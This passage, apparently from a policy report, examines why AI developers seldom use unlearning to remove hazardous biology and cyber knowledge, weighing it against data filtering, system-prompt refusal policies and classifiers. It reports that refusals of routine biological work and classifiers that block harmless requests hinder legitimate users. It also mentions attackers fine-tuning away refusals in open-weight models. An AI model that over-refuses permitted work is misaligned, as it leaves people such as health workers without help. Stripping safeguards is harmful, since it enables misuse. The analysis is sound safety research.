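Developers also have customers who need dual-use knowledge. Anthropic objects to data filtering because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The same objection applies to unlearning, as the table of costs shows, because a developer that serves both a vetted laboratory and the public needs a separate copy of the model for each. Making the second copy by unlearning takes little training, but the developer still has to store, run and test it.

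SpaceXAI goes further and rates refusing routine biological work as a risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", arguing that such refusals make it harder for health workers to detect outbreaks. Its comment is about refusals, but by the same reasoning unlearning would be worse, because a model that has the knowledge can grant or refuse a request depending on the context, while a model without it can help neither a doctor nor an attacker. Tests by LatchBio, a biology software company, suggest that Grok 4.6 distinguishes between legitimate and dangerous requests fairly well. It scored highest of the models tested on a benchmark that rewards refusing disguised dangerous tasks and completing routine ones. LatchBio attributes this mainly to the model's own intelligence rather than to filters around it.

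xAI finds it much harder in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry to identify topics that help only attackers. Li and colleagues made much the same point in 2024 about unlearning cybersecurity knowledge.

### Reasons that outsiders infer

Easier safeguards probably explain much of the low uptake of unlearning for served models, although none of the companies here says it compared the resources each method requires. xAI reports that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers, and it can rewrite that text in an afternoon. It can also replace a filter without changing the model. Unlearning requires another training run and new tests of everything the model is supposed to do, all of which must be repeated for the next model. However, Anthropic finds it difficult to make classifiers and refusals robust without also blocking harmless requests.

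For open-weight models, weak robustness is the better explanation. O'Brien and colleagues describe existing unlearning methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate. OpenAI worried that attackers would fine-tune away the refusals in gpt-oss. It did not discuss unlearning in that context, but the relearning tests give it reason to doubt that unlearning would withstand fine-tuning either.

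Developers may also face no outside pressure to use unlearning. For its safety work, xAI cites its own framework, general standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and industry practice. These standards are voluntary. A company that can meet its own risk targets with filters and refusals has little reason to add a method that might make its model worse at biology.

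The case for unlearning is strongest when a model has already been trained. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after months of training can no longer filter the data or use GRAM, which has to be in place from the first step. Baracaldo points out that unlearning lets a company patch a model each time it finds a problem and keep its other defences in place. Her team took 224 seconds to cut a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8%. Nobody has shown that a patch for hazardous biology can be as quick and also survive retraining, but it might not need to survive retraining if the developer hosts the model and doesn't offer fine-tuning.
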